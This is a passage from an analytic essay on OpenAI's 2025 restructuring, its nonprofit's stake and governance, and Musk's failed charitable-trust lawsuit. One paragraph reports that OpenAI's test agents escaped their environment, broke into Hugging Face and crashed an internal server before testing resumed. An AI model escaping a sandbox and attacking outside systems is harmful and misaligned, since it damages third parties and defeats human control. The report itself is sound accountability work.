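A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, nearly twice the $260 billion under discussion when Musk bid. OpenAI had reportedly considered giving the nonprofit about 25 percent even then, so most of the increase in the stake's value came from the company's growth, not from better terms for the nonprofit. Musk's offer equaled 37 percent of the $260 billion valuation, and the same share of $500 billion would be $185 billion. But his offer was for everything, including the control that the nonprofit did not sell.

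A better test is what the nonprofit gave up. If OpenAI makes $100 trillion, as in the podcast example discussed earlier, the nonprofit would have collected about $99 trillion under the old caps. Its 26 percent share would now be $26 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. If OpenAI makes only $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $130 billion, whereas under the old terms it might have received little beyond its reported 2 percent, or $10 billion. The recapitalization gave the nonprofit a much larger share of ordinary success in exchange for much of its claim on extreme success. That may be sensible for a charity that wants to make grants soon, but it is harder to defend for one whose founding concern was what happens to the wealth if AGI arrives.

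The warrant is meant to restore some of the lost claim. It gives the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain objected that outsiders could not judge the exchange without the warrant's terms and the details of the old caps. It also warned that a deadline rewards the nonprofit for speed when caution might serve the public better.

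At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing reported in December 2026. Those rights are probably the warrant.

### Whether a fair price is enough

Writing about the December 2024 plan, Jill Horwitz and Rose Chan Loui argued that no price could have settled the matter, because a charity's purpose is a public promise and its board normally needs a court's approval to redirect assets to a different one. Under cy pres, OpenAI would have had to show that its old purpose had become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The purpose was plainly still lawful and possible. A purpose can become wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, but OpenAI was complaining of the opposite. Because the purpose was to protect humanity, "not to win the race," they doubted that investors' dislike of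 the nonprofit's constraints would persuade a court that it had become impracticable.

Even if OpenAI had passed that test, Horwitz and Chan Loui doubted that the new purpose was close enough to the old one. Grants for health care and education can do a lot of good but have little to do with making AGI safe. They would have accepted a nonprofit that was separate from the company rather than its parent, provided it received full value, had a majority of directors with no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and spent its time monitoring AI companies.

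According to Chan Loui, OpenAI argued that the December plan would change only the nonprofit's activities, because spending its share of the profits on good causes would still benefit humanity. She thought this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI. She seems right, because if spending money on any good cause counted as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, the stated purpose would restrict almost nothing.

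The May 2025 reversal gave OpenAI a much better answer to the claim that it had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI rejected the claim and could now tell California that the nonprofit would keep both its mission and its control. It added that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the old structure, and that falling behind would leave AGI to companies with no charitable mission. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles, that to be effective "OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." But it also committed in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Staying at the frontier is therefore a means to OpenAI's charitable purpose, which could at some point require it to give up that position.

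No court has ruled on whether the October 2025 deal needed cy pres. The attorneys general only declined to object, and the California agreement does not affect anyone's rights in other litigation. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still considered it "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission, mainly because commercial goals now compete with the mission outside safety decisions and the nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI. The cy pres objection looks nearly decisive against the December plan but weaker against the final deal, because the purpose in the nonprofit's charter did not change. The remaining question is mostly whether the directors use the control they kept.

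Older conversions dealt with that problem by separating the charity from the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) recounts that when California's nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the proceeds went to independently governed foundations. Those foundations did not control the insurers, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit controls the company and has very little independence from it.

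### The agreements in practice

At first, Zico Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He joined the safety committee and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board. His appointment satisfied the requirement, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. Two of the nine, who joined in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on putting the mission ahead of private interests, which the company's compliance officer helps provide.

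The safety committee has used its powers to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data, as Not For Private Gain (2026) reports in a review of OpenAI's compliance.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers. The company fixed the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. These were safety decisions, which must be based only on the mission, and the review rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with that rule. The rating is fair if it means only that noncompliance is possible, because a bad decision does not show that anyone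 put profit first, and it is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings.

The review found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and as of early September the nonprofit had no chief executive. The company had not yet published the first annual report on its mission, which the agreements require. At trial Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that "ensures safety." This division of labor is close to the one in the abandoned December plan.

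*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping "safety" from its mission. The word is missing from the mission statement in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, *Form 990*. But the certificate of incorporation is the legally important text. It refers to efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology, and OpenAI agreed with California not to change the mission stated there.

The nonprofit's tax classification affects both its grants and its control. As a public charity, which Aprill argues it remains, the nonprofit does not have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year, as private foundations do. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the nonprofit awarded about $41 million in 2025 and pledged $1 billion in grants in March 2026. A payout rule would force it to raise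 cash, probably by selling shares. Section 4943 of the tax code would be a bigger obstacle, because it generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. Reclassification as a private foundation could therefore lead to much larger grants, but it could also force the nonprofit to give up part of the stake that supports its control.

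## Musk v. OpenAI and a donor's power to enforce the rules

Musk no longer had any role in OpenAI when he sued it in August 2024. He needed standing, the right to bring a particular claim, before a court would hear his complaints about its charitable assets. He claimed standing based on money he had given OpenAI years earlier.

Brunson thought this would be very hard because, in his view, a disappointed donor can generally only stop giving. In the Fortune interview, published on the first day of the trial, Roytburg paraphrases him as allowing one exception, fraud, which requires proof that someone lied to the donor at the time of the gift. Brunson said Musk would need an explicit promise, such as an email from Altman guaranteeing that OpenAI would "never try to make this a profitable business," but he was "skeptical that such an email exists."

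Brunson also expected Musk's personal life to hurt his case. Musk had to persuade jurors that he had relied on what OpenAI's founders told him, so anything that made him look dishonest or forgetful would weaken it. The judge had barred questions about his alleged ketamine use but allowed some about the 2017 Burning Man festival, where OpenAI's lawyers said important conversations took place. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of his children, was due to testify. Brunson suggested that concern for his reputation might lead Musk to settle.

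### The charitable trust claim

Musk's main argument at trial was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use given property for a particular charitable purpose. California law requires a donor who intends to create a trust, some property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. It doesn't require fraud, so OpenAI's founders could have meant what they said in 2016, changed their minds in 2019 and still have breached a trust.

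Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent through September 2020. He said he gave on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and open-source its technology. OpenAI replied that he had given the money for its general purposes, and such a gift does not create a trust.

The distinction between the two is slight. Leaving money to a hospital does not create a trust, but specifying that the money is "to support medical research" does. Musk's alleged conditions were hard to classify because they described what OpenAI already was when he donated.

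### The rulings of March 2025 and January 2026

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion while the case went on. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), written by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk had emails but no contract or gift document, and there was evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chance of winning "a toss-up," which is not enough for an injunction.

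The rest of her reasoning favored him. If a trust existed and OpenAI was breaching it, she wrote, the balance of equities (the court's comparison of what is fair to each side) "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs," because Altman and Brockman had made founding commitments not to enrich themselves. She also accepted that the public suffers irreparable harm when tax-deductible gifts fund a conversion, and she offered an early trial.

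Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust." According to Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, Michael Dorff of UCLA also considered the ruling a big win for Musk, partly because directors who completed a conversion could be personally liable if a court later found it illegal. Two months later OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the threat of a trial may have contributed.

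In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing, that there was no trust to enforce and that his fraud claims were too late. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected all of these arguments on January 15, 2026, in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Of Gonzalez Rogers's rulings, the one on standing conflicts most with Brunson's general rule. Under the 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, the person who created a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it. But in 1964 California's Supreme Court held that people with a "special interest" in a trust could sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA for failing to find a qualified surgeon for a research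 chair the donor had endowed. The 2012 Restatement lists the trust's creator among those who may sue, and Gonzalez Rogers followed it.

OpenAI's second objection to Musk's standing was that much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a sponsor such as Fidelity legally owns the money and the donor only recommends where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before it reached the charity. The judge disagreed, partly because the sponsors had followed his recommendations and partly because OpenAI's rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. The parties also disputed whether Musk had attached his two conditions, so that question had to go to trial.

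### Brockman's notes

Musk's best evidence of deception came from autumn 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. In September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a "firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis, and in November Altman and Brockman both reassured Musk again.

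In private notes from that November, however, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." ("B-corp" here means a public benefit corporation.) He expected Musk's account to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him." He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk.

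These notes are strong evidence of Brockman's thinking but weaker evidence of any promise. Altman's enthusiasm was not a guarantee, and in January 2018 Brockman told Musk only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. None of this is as explicit as the email Brunson had in mind, but Gonzalez Rogers did not require it to be. California law treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a misrepresentation, and she thought the notes could be read as showing an intent to deceive.

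The timing of Musk's gifts was a bigger problem for the fraud claim. Musk testified before trial that he began in 2017 to suspect he was "being swindled" and then stopped his quarterly gifts. After leaving the board in February 2018, he gave just under $10 million more, all for rent. Lies told in late 2017 cannot have induced most of the $38 million. The judge said the timing affected the damages or the filing deadline, not whether the statements could count as fraud.

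The trust claim depended less on the notes than on the terms of Musk's donations. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came with no conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also argued the donations were not specific enough to create a trust. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), the company also said it had spent the money "exactly as intended."

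Musk's conduct helped the defense. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he had once proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow," and he testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to "stealing the charity." That testimony makes it hard to believe that he donated on the condition that OpenAI never have a for-profit arm, though he could still have donated on the narrower condition that the charity remain in control of that arm.

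### The end of the fraud claims

On April 24, 2026, three days before Brunson's remarks appeared, the judge dismissed Musk's claims of fraud and constructive fraud at Musk's request, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's fraud claims in OpenAI case at his request* (2026). Two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit gained at someone else's expense. Microsoft remained a defendant, accused of aiding the breach of trust.

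Musk said he dropped the fraud claims to "streamline the case." By then, he also had less to gain from proving fraud. He had stopped seeking compensation for himself, and the judge had ruled that this made punitive damages unavailable (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*, 2026).

By the time Fortune published the interview, Musk had abandoned the one exception Brunson described and was relying on a theory the article does not mention. His right to sue was still in dispute during the trial. On April 30, MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reported that the two sides were arguing over whether OpenAI had "solicited" his gifts, an issue under the statute that Musk said gave him the right to sue.

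### The verdict

Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and return as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

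The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed both claims and the claim against Microsoft. She said the evidence for the finding was so substantial that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

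Goldman gives the deadline as three years. The clock starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to, so Musk's suit was late if he knew enough before August 2021. (In January the judge had applied a shorter limit, two years, to unjust enrichment.) Musk said he learned the truth only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. The District Court's January order lists several earlier warnings:

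- In August 2018 Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit partnership.
- In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement, and Musk asked him to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
- In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

Musk's best answer was that he knew about the subsidiary but not how much it had taken from the charity. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told him OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, or that investors' profits were capped at more than $250 billion. That is a fair point about 2019, but it is harder to reconcile with what Musk wrote in 2020.

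Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact. As of early December 2026, there were no press reports of a notice of appeal in this case or of a ruling.

The finding that Musk, as a donor, waited too long to sue sets no rule about what a charity may do with its assets. The outcome therefore does not create the "precedent to loot charities" that Musk alleges in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

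### How Brunson's analysis held up

Brunson was right to doubt that Musk would win, but none of his reasons decided the case. He doesn't mention the filing deadline in the comments Fortune attributes to him, although OpenAI had raised it six months earlier.

Brunson's general rule about donors did not keep Musk out of court. Gonzalez Rogers twice found that Musk had standing, and the verdict did not change those rulings. But they do not help most donors, because she treated Musk as the creator of a trust, and a gift to a charity's general purposes does not create one. For donors who make that kind of gift, Brunson's advice to stop giving is still about right. The jury never reached the question of whether Musk was one of them.

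Nobody tested the fraud exception at trial. Brunson set a stricter standard than the judge, who was ready to let a jury hear the fraud claim without an explicit guarantee. But Brunson's doubt that a guarantee existed looks justified. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no "smoking-gun document."

Brunson was also right that credibility would dominate the testimony. The judge said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe." But credibility may not have decided the verdict, because jurors could have worked out what Musk knew, and when, from his emails and posts alone. Brunson mentioned a settlement only as a possibility, and the parties did not reach one.

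### Whether donors should be able to sue

The case for letting donors sue rests partly on the limits of public enforcement. California's Supreme Court reasoned in 1964 that relying on the attorney general alone was impractical, and that no rule or policy prevented others from supplementing that office's power. The 2012 Restatement adds that society has an interest in honoring donors' reasonable expectations. A donor like Musk can also pay for years of litigation.

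Musk's suit brought out evidence relevant to judging the restructuring, including Brockman's notes and a 2022 plan, shared with Microsoft, to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk." An attorney general can also demand such documents, but may never publish them.

The case for leaving enforcement to attorneys general starts with donors' motives. Musk ran a competitor, had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets and wanted the court to remove his rivals from their jobs. Even the 1964 decision aimed to protect charities from "harassing litigation." Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract is like a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. The comparison overstates a charity's freedom, since a grown child may do anything lawful but a charity's assets remain tied to its purposes. That does not mean the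 donor should be the one to enforce those purposes.

A donor's suit can also reopen what the states have settled. In an April filing, OpenAI (2026) reminded the court that Musk had once sought an injunction by arguing that the company lacked approval from the two attorneys general. By the time of the trial, both had agreed not to object. A victory for Musk could have undone a structure they had spent more than a year reviewing. That might have been a good result if they had negotiated badly, but the public would have depended on a competitor to achieve it.

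The time limit on a private claim also depends on what the plaintiff knew. Musk's case ended because of what he knew in 2020, which has no bearing on whether OpenAI used its charitable assets properly. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reasonably takes this as a sign that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules.

California already has a compromise for self-dealing claims. Only the attorney general, the charity or its members, its directors and officers, and people the attorney general authorizes may sue. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's self-dealing claim in March 2025 because he belonged to none of these groups. He had asked the attorney general for authorization and received no reply. Applying the same rule to charitable trusts would let a wealthy donor pay for a case while the state screened out abusive ones, but it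 would not help when the attorney general fails to act.
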